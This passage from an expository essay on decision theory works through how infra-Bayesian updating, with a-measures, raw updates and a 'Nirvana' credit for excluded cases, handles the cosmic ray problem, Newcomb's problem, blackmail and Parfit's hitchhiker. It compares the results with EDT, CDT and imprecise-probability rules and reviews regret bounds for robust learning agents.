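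They also prove that conditioning every member is optimal both before and after the observation if the set is *rectangular*. A rectangular set contains every combination of the probabilities its members give to the observations with the probabilities they give to everything else after each observation. Eve could make her set rectangular by adding the missing combinations. One of them would combine P1's belief that taking the $100 means a ray with P2's belief that taking the $1 means a ray, which would make a ray certain. So she could restore consistency only by giving up her knowledge that rays are rare, the one thing she knows from physics and not from predicting herself.

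The reply to the charge of dilation is that the vagueness may be justified. In Walley's case, someone who has seen the first toss doesn't know what it indicates about the second. Bradley defends credal sets against what he calls the "so-called problem of dilation", and argues more generally that under severe uncertainty, rationality may do no more than rule out some options. On that view, one might keep the generalised Bayes rule and reject the maxmin rule. An alternative he discusses is Levi's *E-admissibility*, which allows any option that is best under at least one member of the set. But the $1 is best under P1 and the $100 is best under P2, so Eve may take either. Using a weighted average of the best and worst cases isn't much better. With the cheaper bill, the $100 would come out ahead only if she gave the best case more than 80 per cent of the weight.

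Pires makes the most direct case for conditioning every prior in the set. She argues that a cautious agent wouldn't reject a prior unless she was sure that it couldn't be the true one. Pires concedes that the rule may look extreme, because the agent keeps using priors that gave the event a very small probability. She also derives the rule from an axiom. Suppose that after learning of an event, the agent would value an option at exactly y. Then before learning of it, a gamble that gives her the option if the event happens and y if it doesn't should also be worth y to her. Pires proves that if every prior gives the event a positive probability, a maxmin agent who meets Pires's other conditions satisfies this axiom only by conditioning every prior.

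Maximum-likelihood updating slightly violates the axiom in Eve's case. Under this rule, taking the $100 is worth exactly $100, but a gamble that gives her the consequences of taking the $100 if she takes it, and $100 otherwise, is worth $99.999 under P1. The generalised Bayes rule satisfies the axiom exactly, but with the cheaper bill it costs her about $99.

This doesn't refute Pires, whose axiom compares an option with a fixed sum after one event. To apply it to Eve's choice, we have to fill in −$900 for the cases where she doesn't take the $100 and −$499 for the cases where she doesn't take the $1. The two gambles then differ in what she receives in the cases she is supposed to set aside. Gilboa and Schmeidler fill in the same amount in both gambles.

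## Updating without renormalising: the infra-Bayesian answer

Gilboa and Schmeidler's update and the generalised Bayes rule differ in the value they give to the cases an agent sets aside. Appel's treatment of the cosmic ray depends on the same choice. When Eve supposes that she takes the $100, she leaves the probabilities of the cases where she takes it unchanged and assigns a fixed utility to every case where she doesn't. She then does the same for the $1. If she believes P1, the hypothesis on which only a ray can make her take the $100, she now ranks the $100 first.

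In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel and Kosoy (writing as Diffractor and Vanessa) present the theory more broadly, as a way for an agent to learn even when none of its hypotheses is exactly true. They now recommend that newcomers start with Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, because their own series, which includes Appel's account of the cosmic ray, uses obsolete notation.

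### One event for all options, or one for each

Conditioning ends with renormalisation, the division that makes the remaining probabilities sum to one again. Without this step, the agent has a *measure*, which is like a probability distribution except that its total needn't be one.

Appel points out that an agent who compares several options after a single event can skip renormalising. Suppose she thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased to land heads nine times in ten. She sees it land heads once and can bet $1 on the next toss. The surviving measure for "heads, then heads" is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.53, and for "heads, then tails" it is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.17. Renormalising divides both by 0.7, the prior probability of the first head, and gives 0.757 and 0.243. Betting on heads is better by the same ratio either way.

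In general, if hypothesis i has prior weight wᵢ and assigns probabilities Pᵢ, the probability of B after learning A is

P(B given A) = [sum of wᵢ × Pᵢ(A and B)] / [sum of wᵢ × Pᵢ(A)]

The denominator doesn't depend on B, so it is the same for every bet. Without renormalisation, the weights stay as they were, and the measure left in each hypothesis shows how well it predicted A. The main practical drawback is that the numbers shrink with every update.

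This doesn't carry over to Eve, who supposes a different event for each act. Let the ray probability be 0.001, which is unrealistically high but keeps the figures readable. Under P1, the measure that remains totals 0.001 when she supposes taking the $100 and 0.999 when she supposes taking the $1.

If she leaves out the renormalisation, the $100 comes to 0.001 × (−$900) = −$0.90 and the $1 to about $1.00. The $1 still ranks higher, but an irrelevant debt can now reverse the ranking. Suppose she also has to repay $1,000 whatever she does. The $100 then comes to 0.001 × (−$1,900) = −$1.90 and the $1 to 0.999 × (−$999), or about −$998, so the $100 ranks far higher. The debt would have lowered every option by the same amount with a single event, but with two events almost all of it counts against the $1 and only a thousandth of it against the $100.

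Discarding a case without renormalising amounts to giving it a utility of zero, but the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. An agent that doesn't renormalise therefore has to assign utilities to the discarded cases explicitly.

### A measure and a number

Infra-Bayesianism records this in an *a-measure*, short for affine measure. An a-measure is a pair (m, b), where m is a measure over the possible outcomes and b is a number, never negative, that stands for utility already guaranteed. Eve's dilemma has four outcomes, so an a-measure for her consists of five numbers, namely a weight for each outcome and b. If utilities run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and f gives the utility of each outcome, the pair values f at

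m(f) + b

where m(f) is the sum of each outcome's weight times its utility. An ordinary probability distribution is the case where the weights sum to one and b is zero.

An *infradistribution* is a suitable set of a-measures, and its *worst-case expectation* is the lowest value that any member gives:

E(f) = the minimum, over every (m, b) in the set, of m(f) + b

A credal set is an infradistribution in which every b is zero and every m is a probability distribution. Its E(f) is the lower expectation that the maxmin rule uses.

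A suitable set must give the value 0 to an option worth 0 in every outcome, and the value 1 to an option worth 1 in every outcome. It must also limit how much measure its members can contain. If two sets give every option the same value, they count as the same belief, and the theory uses the largest such set to represent it.

Appel and Kosoy show that one can also work with the function E alone, without the set. In ordinary probability, which uses a single distribution, tossing a fair coin to choose between two options is worth exactly the average of the two. Under an infradistribution, it is worth at least the average and may be worth more, as it was for the agent who saw the light and tossed a coin to guess the machine's number.

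### What to count when the event does not happen

A *raw update* needs two things, the event L that the agent learns or supposes, and a function g that gives a utility to each outcome in which L doesn't happen. The value of f after the update is

E(the function that equals f where L happens and g where it does not)

Updating an a-measure leaves the part of m inside L unchanged, converts the part outside L into utility at the rate g specifies, and adds that utility to b. The theory needs a-measures because updating a credal set this way usually doesn't produce another credal set. The remaining weights no longer sum to one, and b is no longer zero.

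If the agent has a single prior and compares options after a single event, g adds the same amount to every option and so doesn't affect the choice. With several distributions, g can change the choice because it affects which distribution gives the lowest value.

For an ordinary observation, Appel says, g should be the agent's actual utility in the cases that didn't happen. This removes the inconsistency in the light example. Suppose the light comes on, and the agent sets g to what her original plan of always guessing 1 would have earned if the light had stayed off. By the author's calculation, guessing 1 is then worth $20, as she planned. In the worst case, where the light comes on exactly when the number is 1, tossing a coin is worth only $10 and guessing 0 is worth nothing. So she keeps to her plan and has no reason to pay someone to cover the light.

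That choice of g is useless for comparing one's own acts. If Eve supposes she takes the $100 and fills in her real payoffs for the cases where she takes the $1, she gets P1's overall expectation, which is 0.999 × $1 + 0.001 × (−$900), or about 10 cents. She gets the same result if she supposes she takes the $1. Appel argues that acts need different treatment anyway, because someone who decides to do one thing stops caring what would have happened if she had done another. This suggests making g a constant, and the obvious choices are the lowest and highest values on the scale.

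Appel compares them using a set of two distributions, which gave the event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. With g = 0, the first keeps a measure of 0.2 and the second 0.8, and b is zero for both. Suppose an option is worth 0.5 under both distributions if the event happens. Its value is then 0.1 under the first and 0.4 under the second. The agent goes by the lowest value, so she uses the distribution that gave the event the *lower* probability. Rescaling the whole set afterwards doesn't change which distribution gives the lowest value, because it multiplies both values by the same factor.

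With g = 1, the discarded probability becomes guaranteed utility. The option is now worth 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 under the first distribution and 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 under the second, so the agent uses the second, which gave the event a high probability. This result is more sensible because the event did happen.

The general rule for g = 1 is easier to read as a shortfall from the best possible outcome:

value of f after learning L = 1 − the maximum, over every P in the set, of P(L) × (1 − the expected value of f given L under P)

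A distribution therefore has more influence the more probable it made the event and the worse its forecast, so a very bad forecast can make up for a low probability. In another of Appel's examples, one distribution gives probability 1 to the agent adopting a policy and values the policy at 0.8. Another gives the policy a probability of only 0.3 and a value of 0.1. The shortfalls are 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the agent values the policy at 1 − 0.27 = 0.73 rather than 0.8. Maximum-likelihood updating would have dropped the second distribution. This doesn't contradict the equivalence stated in Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), because no single non-additive probability can represent this pair of distributions.

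Pires and Appel also differ in their reasons for choosing the best prize. Pires reports a psychological reason, disappointment at the event, while Appel's is logical. Adding members to a set can only lower its worst case, so a set with no members has the highest value on the scale, and it represents a contradiction. If an agent has learned L, any outcome outside L contradicts what she knows, and Appel proves that treating those outcomes as contradictions gives exactly the raw update with g = 1. But this argument applies to any event, and Appel doesn't use g = 1 for ordinary observations, so the further claim about no longer caring is needed to explain why an agent's own acts should be the exception.

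Utility must also have an upper limit. Without one, a contradiction has infinite value, and the update assigns infinite utility to any act whose probability is below 1 under every distribution in the set. Under P1, Eve isn't quite certain to take either sum, so both would have infinite utility and she couldn't choose between them.

### Appel's version of the dilemma

Appel replaces the two sums with two paths. If no ray strikes, going right is worth 0.5 and going left is worth 0.4. A ray reverses the agent's choice and damages its later decisions so badly that either path is worth 0. The agent is almost certain it will go left, and it expects to go right only if a ray strikes.

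Appel first writes this as a single distribution, with probability 0.999 of going left unharmed and 0.001 of going right because of a ray. To evaluate going left, the agent keeps the 0.999 and converts the remaining 0.001 into guaranteed utility:

going left: 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.4006

going right: 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999

The agent goes right, and Appel describes it as delighted to find that it can "defy destiny". Its distribution still associates going right with a ray, but that association now has a weight of only 0.001.

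*Diagonalisation* means acting against a prediction of one's own act, and other decision theories use it to keep bad expectations from becoming self-fulfilling. An agent following modal decision theory reasons by proofs and takes any act it can prove it won't take. An agent that relies on a logical inductor has to randomise with a low probability. Appel notes that agents using these theories diagonalise only when an act is impossible or extremely improbable, whereas an agent using the update with g = 1 diagonalises much more readily. By the author's calculation, if going right always meant a ray, the agent in this example would still go right if it thought it had less than a 37.5 per cent chance of doing so.

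### The same calculation for Eve

The following calculation applies Appel's method to the original dilemma and is the author's own. The utility scale runs from 0 at −$999, the worst outcome Eve can suffer, to 1 at $10,000, an arbitrary sum well above anything on offer. On this scale $1 is worth 1,000/10,999 = 0.0909, and −$900 is worth 99/10,999 = 0.0090. Under P1, with a ray probability of 0.001, the scores for g = 1 are

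taking the $100: 0.001 × 0.0090 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.9990

taking the $1: 0.999 × 0.0909 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.0918

Eve now takes the $100, although she started out convinced that she would take the $1. That expectation no longer sustains itself, because it gives her a reason to take the $100. An expectation of taking the $100 would undermine itself in the same way.

These figures follow the same pattern as Appel's. The $100 scores 0.999, as going right does in Appel's example, because in both cases almost the whole score is credit for the cases where the agent does something else. The $1 scores lower than going left only because $1 is near the bottom of a scale that reaches $10,000. If the scale stopped at $100, the $100 would still score higher, at 0.9991 against 0.9100 for the $1. Making rays rarer strengthens the result. At one in a million the $100 scores 0.999999, whereas under ordinary conditioning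 P1 made the $100 worth −$900 however rare rays were.

Comparing this with other ways of updating on the same belief shows which part of the method is responsible.

| Update under P1, ray probability 0.001 | Score of the $100 | Score of the $1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition and renormalise | 0.0090 | 0.0909 | $1 |
| Raw update, g = 0 | 0.000009 | 0.0908 | $1 |
| Raw update, g = 1 | 0.9990 | 0.0918 | $100 |

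Eve needs both to leave out the renormalisation and to set g to 1. If she leaves out the renormalisation but uses g = 0, the $1 wins by even more. If she sets g to 1 but renormalises after each update, she subtracts the 0.999 of guaranteed utility from the score of the $100 and divides the remainder by 0.001, which gives 0.0090 again. For a single distribution, the renormalised infra-Bayesian update is the same as ordinary conditioning whatever g is.

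A credit g far smaller than $10,000 is enough to make her take the $100. In dollars, taking the $100 scores 0.999g − $0.90 and taking the $1 scores 0.001g + $0.999, so taking the $100 scores higher whenever g is more than about $1.90. If the chance of a cosmic ray is one in a million, g only has to exceed about $1.001. Under P1, taking the $100 is almost impossible, so supposing that she takes it leaves her with little except g. She is in effect comparing g with the $1 she expects to get.

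The value of the $100 therefore has almost no effect on the calculation that favours taking it. Under P1, taking it scores between 0.999 and 1 whatever the outcome. Eve makes the right choice in the original dilemma, but not because $100 is more than $1. If the $100 were replaced with an empty envelope, and the scale started a dollar lower to allow for that, she would take the envelope just as readily.

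Appel acknowledges that it would be bad if someone launched nuclear weapons because they had thought it very unlikely that they would. Appel argues that the mistake is describing the problem with a single distribution, which an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need to do.

### More than one distribution

Appel gives two further versions of the dilemma, each with a set of two distributions. In one version, the agent certainly goes left unharmed under the first distribution, and certainly goes right and is struck by a ray under the second. If it supposes going left, the first distribution gives 0.4 and the second, which rules this out, gives 1, so the worst case is 0.4. If it supposes going right, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the worst case is 0. The agent therefore goes left. Appel considers this correct, because the set describes a world in which the agent is free to choose but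 going right really does cause the ray to strike.

In the other version, the agent may intend either path, and a ray reverses its intention with probability 0.001 in both cases. Going right scores 0.999 under the distribution where the agent intends to go left, and 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.5005 under the one where it intends to go right. The worst-case score is 0.5005 for going right and 0.4006 for going left. The agent goes right, this time because 0.5 is more than 0.4.

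| The agent's belief | Score of going left | Score of going right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It intends to go left; a ray is unlikely | 0.4006 | 0.999 | Right |
| It goes left unharmed, or goes right with a ray | 0.4 | 0 | Left |
| It may intend either; a ray is unlikely both ways | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | Right |

The agent diagonalises only if every distribution in its set makes the act improbable. A single distribution that assigns the act a high probability is usually enough to prevent this, because the agent then judges the act by its consequences under that distribution. Someone who wants to avoid launching weapons therefore needs a distribution under which she is certain to launch them and the result is terrible. Appel recommends having one distribution for each act.

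Appel also explains why an agent should be so uncertain about itself. An agent that diagonalises can read its own prediction, think further and then act against it. To the predictor, the agent is an opponent with more computing power, and no fixed probability is safe against such an opponent. Appel concludes that the agent should be represented by a set of distributions. But this argument depends on the agent using the update with g = 1, since that is what makes it act against its predictions. An agent that followed CDT wouldn't act against them in this way.

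### The same device without guaranteed utility

A newer formulation does without the number b. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, which covers the same material as the fifth part of Gelb's series, measures losses instead of utilities and assumes the worst case by taking the highest expected loss. It replaces a-measures with *contributions*, which are like probability distributions except that their weights may sum to less than one. The missing weight is the probability of a logical contradiction, and it adds nothing to the agent's expected loss.

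In Eve's case, taking the $100 under P1 leaves a weight of 0.001 on an outcome whose loss is 0.991, so the expected loss is 0.00099. Taking the $1 leaves a weight of 0.999 on a loss of 0.909, for an expected loss of 0.908. Each expected loss equals one minus the corresponding earlier score, because assigning zero loss to a contradiction is equivalent to assigning the maximum score to an excluded case.

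The post applies this to problems with a perfect predictor, starting from complete uncertainty about which policy the predictor expects. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes contradicts the hypothesis that the predictor expected the agent to take one, so that hypothesis contributes no loss. Under the remaining hypothesis, that the predictor expected it to take both, the agent gets only $1,000. If it takes one box instead, the remaining hypothesis is that the predictor expected this, and the agent gets $1,000,000. The agent therefore takes one box, as EDT recommends and CDT does not.

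An infra-Bayesian agent disagrees with EDT in a blackmail problem. The agent's house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows the truth and can predict the agent sends a letter only if either the house has no termites and the agent will pay $1,000, or it has termites and the agent won't pay. EDT recommends paying, because once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that there are no termites. In the newer formulation, with a loss of 1 standing for $1,000,000, the policy of paying has a worst-case expected loss of 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099, because the agent pays $1,000 in the 99 per cent of cases without termites and paying does nothing to prevent them. The policy of refusing has a worst-case expected loss of 0.01, so the agent refuses.

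The method thus gives the same answer as EDT in Newcomb's problem and different answers in the blackmail and cosmic ray problems, without using a causal diagram. The general result in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* depends on a condition called pseudocausality, so the method's success in these examples doesn't guarantee success in every problem with a predictor.

The theory doesn't need a diagram, but it still needs causal knowledge. In both of Appel's first two versions, an agent that conditions on going right becomes certain that a ray has struck. The theory recommends different paths in the two versions because only the second version's set contains a distribution on which the agent certainly goes right and is struck. Including that distribution is how the theory expresses the claim that going right causes the ray to strike. Someone has to decide whether to include it, and the conditional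 probabilities can't settle this because they are the same in both versions.

Soares and Fallenstein's agent, which may overheat, can use this to separate two kinds of fault that conditioning mixed together. Suppose working out how to take the $100 gives it a one-in-five chance of overheating, a fault that costs $1,000. The agent adds a distribution in which it is certain to decide on the $100 and overheats one time in five. Ignoring rays, that decision is worth −$100 on average, so the agent takes the $1. Faults that would merely explain an unexpected act stay in the other distribution, where they have little weight. But to write down the set, the agent must already know which faults its choice would cause, and it can't learn that from any method of updating.

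## Leaving one's own choice open, and what that costs

Under P1, Eve expects not to take the $100, so the update with g = 1 makes her take it. If she expects to take the $100, the same update makes her take the $1. The calculations for Eve in this section are the author's own. They keep the ray probability of 0.001 and the utility scale that stops at $10,000.

P2 is the hypothesis that she decides on the $100. On this scale $100 is worth 0.0999, and the −$999 that follows a ray is worth 0. The scores under P2 are

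taking the $100: 0.999 × 0.0999 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.1008

taking the $1: 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.9990

She takes the $1 and gives up $99 only because the act was unlikely. The same happens with any ceiling g above about $101, not just $10,000.

A less extreme self-prediction doesn't help much. The two scores tie when q is about 50.2 per cent. Below that Eve takes the $100, and above it she takes the $1, so she tends to do whatever she thought less likely. The only prediction her choice wouldn't contradict is the one at the tie, where she would have to choose at random. An agent in that position would average just under $50 a choice when it could have had almost $99. With ordinary conditioning, she could at least settle on the $100 if she began by expecting to take it.

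### Both hypotheses at once

Appel's remedy is to put both hypotheses in the set and go by the worst case for each act.

| Eve's belief | Score of the $100 | Score of the $1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 alone | 0.9990 | 0.0918 | $100 |
| P2 alone | 0.1008 | 0.9990 | $1 |
| Both, worst case | 0.1008 | 0.0918 | $100 |

In the bottom row, each act gets its score from the hypothesis under which Eve almost certainly performs it, which is P2 for the $100 and P1 for the $1. The credit for excluded cases adds 0.001 to both scores, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The $100 leads by 0.0090, which is $98.90 in money, compared with $98.80 in the calculation by decisions.

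The size of the prize also matters again. Under P1 alone, Eve would have taken an empty envelope as readily as the $100, but with both hypotheses in the set, the $1 is worth almost exactly a dollar more than the empty envelope.

Eve can add every hypothesis between P1 and P2 without changing the result, because the scores change linearly as q goes from zero to one, so the worst cases stay at the two ends. Her set then contains every possible self-prediction, which makes her totally uncertain about her own choice. Appel calls this uncertainty free will.

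Total uncertainty differs from thinking that the two decisions are equally likely. Someone who puts q at one half has made a prediction and would accept bets at even odds. Eve's set describes what tends to follow each decision and gives no odds on which one she will make. Levi wanted a deliberating agent to have no probabilities for her own acts. Eve comes close to this, except that she has every probability at once. She is still precise about the chance of a ray.

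### Nirvana, and three kinds of hypothesis

In the first version of the theory, an agent that departed from what a hypothesis predicted went to an imaginary state called Nirvana, where it stayed forever and received infinite reward. Appel later derived this device, which had looked like a trick to get the right answers, from the rule that a contradiction has the highest value on the scale. If a hypothesis describes a complete history, including the agent's acts, an agent that does something else contradicts the hypothesis and gets the highest value. Appel proves that the expected utilities are the same whether one writes that value as a number or as an extra state that the agent values at the maximum.

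The agent assumes the worst, so it doesn't expect to reach Nirvana. It assumes instead that its act will fit whatever history comes about. Appel summarizes this by saying that decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent. Eve takes the $100 because that almost rules out the history in which she takes the $1.

Appel distinguishes three kinds of hypothesis by how the agent's behaviour can affect what happens. Under a *causal* hypothesis, the environment responds only to the acts the agent performs. Under an *acausal* hypothesis, what happens can depend on the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. A *pseudocausal* hypothesis covers only histories, which include the agent's acts, and the policy matters because it makes some of those histories impossible.

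Eve's dilemma calls for a pseudocausal hypothesis. A causal one would be enough if she could start by assuming that a ray is equally likely whichever sum she takes. But she starts, as an embedded agent does, with beliefs such as P1 and P2, in which her act is one event among others. She doesn't need an acausal hypothesis, because nobody in the dilemma inspects or predicts her policy.

### Older ways of defying a prediction

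Agents that reason by proofs already had a cruder device, the *chicken rule*. Before comparing its options, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take a particular option. If it finds one, it takes that option at once, which makes the proof's conclusion false. An agent that reasons soundly will therefore never find such a proof. In the five-and-ten problem, for example, a proof that the agent takes the $5 would make it take the $10 instead.

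Modal decision theory gets the same effect without a separate rule. Its agent looks for the act that provably brings the most utility. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if the agent can prove that it won't take an act, it can also prove that taking it would bring the highest possible utility, and it then takes the act. Appel regards this theory as a special case of the infra-Bayesian one.

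Neither device helps Eve. She can't prove that her hand won't take the $100, because a cosmic ray might make it do so. That possibility kept EDT from dividing by zero, but here it prevents the proof that would trigger the chicken rule. Applying the rule to her decision instead of her act would help her if she could prove that she would decide on the $1. But her expectation may rest on 110,000 earlier occasions, which don't amount to a proof.

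The chicken rule also weakens the tickle defence. An EDT agent that already knew it would refuse a blackmailer would learn nothing from refusing. The chicken rule prevents the agent from knowing this, so refusing remains evidence of bad news and the agent may pay.

### Is the credit arbitrary?

It seems odd for Eve to value the $100 by imagining a $10,000 windfall in the cases where she doesn't take it. The reply from contradiction covers only impossible acts, and P1 makes taking the $100 merely improbable. A better reply is that the imagined windfall doesn't affect Eve's choice once her set contains both hypotheses. Any ceiling above about $101 gives the same lead of $98.90.

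That reply works only if Eve's entire belief is the two-member set. But the theory also lets an agent give prior weights to several sets. Suppose Eve gives some weight to P2 on its own, as a confident prediction that she will decide on the $100, and the rest to the set that leaves her choice open. A weight of about 1 per cent on the confident prediction is enough to make her take the $1 if the ceiling is $10,000, or about 10 per cent if the ceiling is $1,000.

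Appel expects this kind of defiance to be brief. Under P2, Eve had a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking the $1, so once she has taken it, the confident prediction loses most of its influence on her later choices. She would probably lose $99 this way only once or twice. An agent that makes a single important choice would have no later choice in which to avoid repeating the mistake.

A low ceiling causes trouble in other problems, such as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a traveller from the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her when they reach the city. In Appel's version, she is right 99 times in 100. Dying is worth 0 to the traveller, surviving and paying 0.4, and surviving without paying 0.5. He is now safe in the city and considers two hypotheses, that she predicted he would pay and that she predicted he would refuse. N is the value of Nirvana.

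| Policy | She predicted payment | She predicted refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 | 0.01 × N |
| Refuse | 0.99 × N | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 |

If N is 100, the worst cases are 0.396 for paying and 0.005 for refusing, so the traveller clearly should pay. If N is 1, they are 0.01 and 0.005. He still pays, but for a poor reason, and Appel warns that slightly different problems would lead such an agent to the wrong choice. A traveller whom the driver wrongly expects to refuse will usually die in the desert, so he rarely gets the chance to prove her wrong. A large N makes up for that rarity. It therefore allows the theory to handle more problems with predictors, but it also makes Eve quicker to defy a confident prediction about herself, and the mathematics doesn't determine how large N should be.

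### Is the worst case too cautious?

Eve assumes the worst only about things to which she has given no probability, so her worst-case rule is a better guide to deciding whether to pick up $100 than it may seem. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, distinguish two ways of combining hypotheses. In a classical mixture, the agent averages over them with prior weights. In a Knightian mixture, it has no grounds for any weights, so it takes the union of the sets and decides by the worst member. If every set has a single member and every mixture is classical, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

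The choice between the two mixtures can cost an agent a lot of money. Suppose Eve thinks there is one chance in a hundred that anyone who takes the $100 will have to pay a $1,000 fine. If she treats this as a probability, the fine costs her $10 on average, and she still takes the $100. If she instead adds an unweighted hypothesis in which she decides on the $100 and the fine is certain, the $100 scores 0.010 and she takes the $1. An agent that treated every remote danger this way would hardly ever act.

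Eve doesn't need pessimism to solve the puzzle. Suppose she gives the excluded cases the lowest utility on the scale and judges each act by its best case. The $100 then scores 0.0998, from P2, and the $1 scores 0.0908, from P1, so she takes the $100 by the same margin as before. She needs a rule that judges each act by the hypothesis that made it likely, and an optimistic rule can do that too.

Kosoy prefers the worst case because it has a guarantee. If an agent can learn a given class of hypotheses and is patient enough, then whenever one of them is true, the agent will get at least the worst-case utility under that hypothesis. Best-case reasoning has no such guarantee. This is a good reason to build a learning agent on the maxmin rule, but it has little to do with cosmic rays.

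### Does everything depend on the choice of hypotheses?

To a large extent it does. Suppose Eve's set contains every self-prediction from 5 per cent upwards. The $1 then scores 0.137 in the worst case, against 0.1008 for the $100, so she takes the $1. For her to take the $100 with the ceiling at $10,000, her set must include at least one hypothesis on which her chance of deciding on the $100 is below about 1 per cent, which is the belief that trapped her under ordinary conditioning.

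Appel's answer is that the agent should work out what would follow each option and combine that with total uncertainty about which one it will take, instead of choosing among predictions of its own behaviour. The resulting belief is a system of counterfactuals and contains no forecast of the choice. A formal check is to update the belief on each option separately and then recombine the results with total uncertainty, which leaves a belief of the right form unchanged.

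The set of P1 and P2 doesn't quite pass this check, because each leaves a 0.001 chance of the other act. A set that passes has one distribution on which Eve certainly takes the $100 and another on which she certainly takes the $1, both with a ray probability of 0.001. Updating with g = 1 then makes the $100 worth $99 and the $1 worth nothing, the same values CDT gives at this ray probability.

CDT therefore reaches the same answer more simply. It needs neither a credal set nor a ceiling on utility, and confidently predicting its own action never leads a CDT agent to do the opposite. This objection seems right for the Cosmic Ray Problem alone. A defender of the infra-Bayesian method has to point to other problems, such as Newcomb's, where the method disagrees with CDT, or to what one can prove with it about agents that must learn their hypotheses.

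### What such an agent can learn

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies an agent that makes a long series of decisions. In each round the agent chooses an act, sees what happens and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A model assigns a convex set of probability distributions to each act. Nature may pick any distribution from that set, and its choice can depend on everything the agent has done so far. A model is true if nature always picks from the model's sets, so several models can be true at once, and none of them has to describe the world exactly.

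They measure success by *regret*, which is the amount by which the agent falls short of a benchmark:

regret after T rounds = T × (the best worst-case reward available under the true model) − (the agent's expected total reward)

An algorithm's regret is the largest value that nature can force while staying within the model. Researchers more often measure regret by comparing the agent with the best act in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid that benchmark because in some problems regret against it must grow exponentially with the number of steps in a round.

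Their algorithm forms its beliefs through something like a prediction market, in which hypotheses bet on what will happen and gain or lose wealth. It then chooses acts at random, with probabilities that balance reward against information about which hypothesis is true, so exploration is built in. The upper and lower bounds on regret don't meet, but they are close enough to determine which classes of models an agent can learn with regret that grows no faster than the number of rounds, T, raised to some power less than one. In one standard setting, with a finite number of states and acts, the upper bound grows with the square root of T, whereas the earlier bound grew with T to the power of two thirds. A hundred times as many rounds then cuts the bound on the average shortfall per round to a tenth of its previous value, compared with a little over a fifth under the earlier bound.

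These results also weaken the objection of excessive caution. An algorithm with low regret on every model in its class will do better when the environment is more favorable than the worst case. Its average reward will be close to or above the highest worst-case value guaranteed by any true model.

Whether the bounds cover Eve depends on what counts as her act. Each model takes the act as an input and does not predict it, so the class cannot contain anything like P1. Suppose her act is her decision, which the algorithm outputs, and a ray is something nature does. The repeated dilemma is then an easy learning problem. Deciding on the $100 brings $98.90 on average, and deciding on the $1 brings about 10 cents, so an agent with low regret will come to decide on the $100 nearly every time. But this is the calculation by decisions, using averages the agent learns from experience. If her act is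 instead what her hand does, the framework's assumption that the agent chooses its acts fails every time a ray strikes.

The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one could match its regret in the setting with finitely many states. *Bandits* are learning problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among fixed options, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies efficiency in robust bandits, which are bandits with imprecise models. It contrasts them with a related kind of online learning in which the agent knows the credal set from the start and can learn efficiently given a suitable optimisation routine. In robust bandits, the agent also has to learn the set, but it competes against an easier benchmark, the worst-case value of the true hypothesis.

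Aryal and colleagues have built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The program stores only the corner points of its set of a-measures, which is enough because the raw update never creates new corners. The agent had lower worst-case regret than standard learners in an environment with Knightian uncertainty, and it took one box in Newcomb's problem. But its update sets g to the agent's actual returns, which would give both of Eve's acts the same score. The program would need to use g = 1 to handle her dilemma.

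Appel's theorems about the three kinds of hypothesis have a related limit, because they assume that an agent following a policy can produce only the histories that the policy allows. If the policy is what Eve decides, a ray that reverses her decision breaks this assumption. The cosmic ray calculations avoid this problem by updating on the act performed. The theorems also assume an agent that never dies or misremembers, and Appel lists removing these assumptions among the problems still to solve.

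## When the corruption reaches perception, memory and reasoning

The ray in the standard dilemma corrupts only the step from Eve's decision to her act. Her eyes, memory of earlier occasions and arithmetic all work. In Appel's version the ray also damages the agent's later decisions, but the damage enters the calculation as a utility of 0, so there is no need to describe how a damaged agent would think. Even the ray that strikes during deliberation changes only a conclusion, not the agent's probabilities.

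Real circuits have no such protection. A particle can alter what a camera records, what a memory chip holds, or the result of a multiplication halfway through an update. A Bayesian agent can account for the possibility that its camera is faulty, and often that its memory is too. Faulty reasoning is much harder to account for, because the agent has to use that same reasoning to do it. The worked figures below are the author's own unless a source is cited.

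### A sensor that sometimes errs

Suppose Eve must choose between two sealed envelopes, A and B. One holds $100 and the other $1, and she has no idea which is which. A camera that can see through paper reads out the letter of the better envelope, but stray particles flip its output one time in ten. If the reading is A, then

P($100 in A given reading A) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

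Opening A is therefore worth 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1 = $90.10. If she takes two more independent readings and goes with the majority, she picks the right envelope 97.2 per cent of the time, which is worth $97.23. She should pay up to $7.13 for the extra readings, and she can work this out without deciding whether to trust the camera.

A camera that is wrong nine times in ten would be just as useful to her, because she could open the envelope it doesn't indicate. Only a camera that is wrong half the time would be useless.

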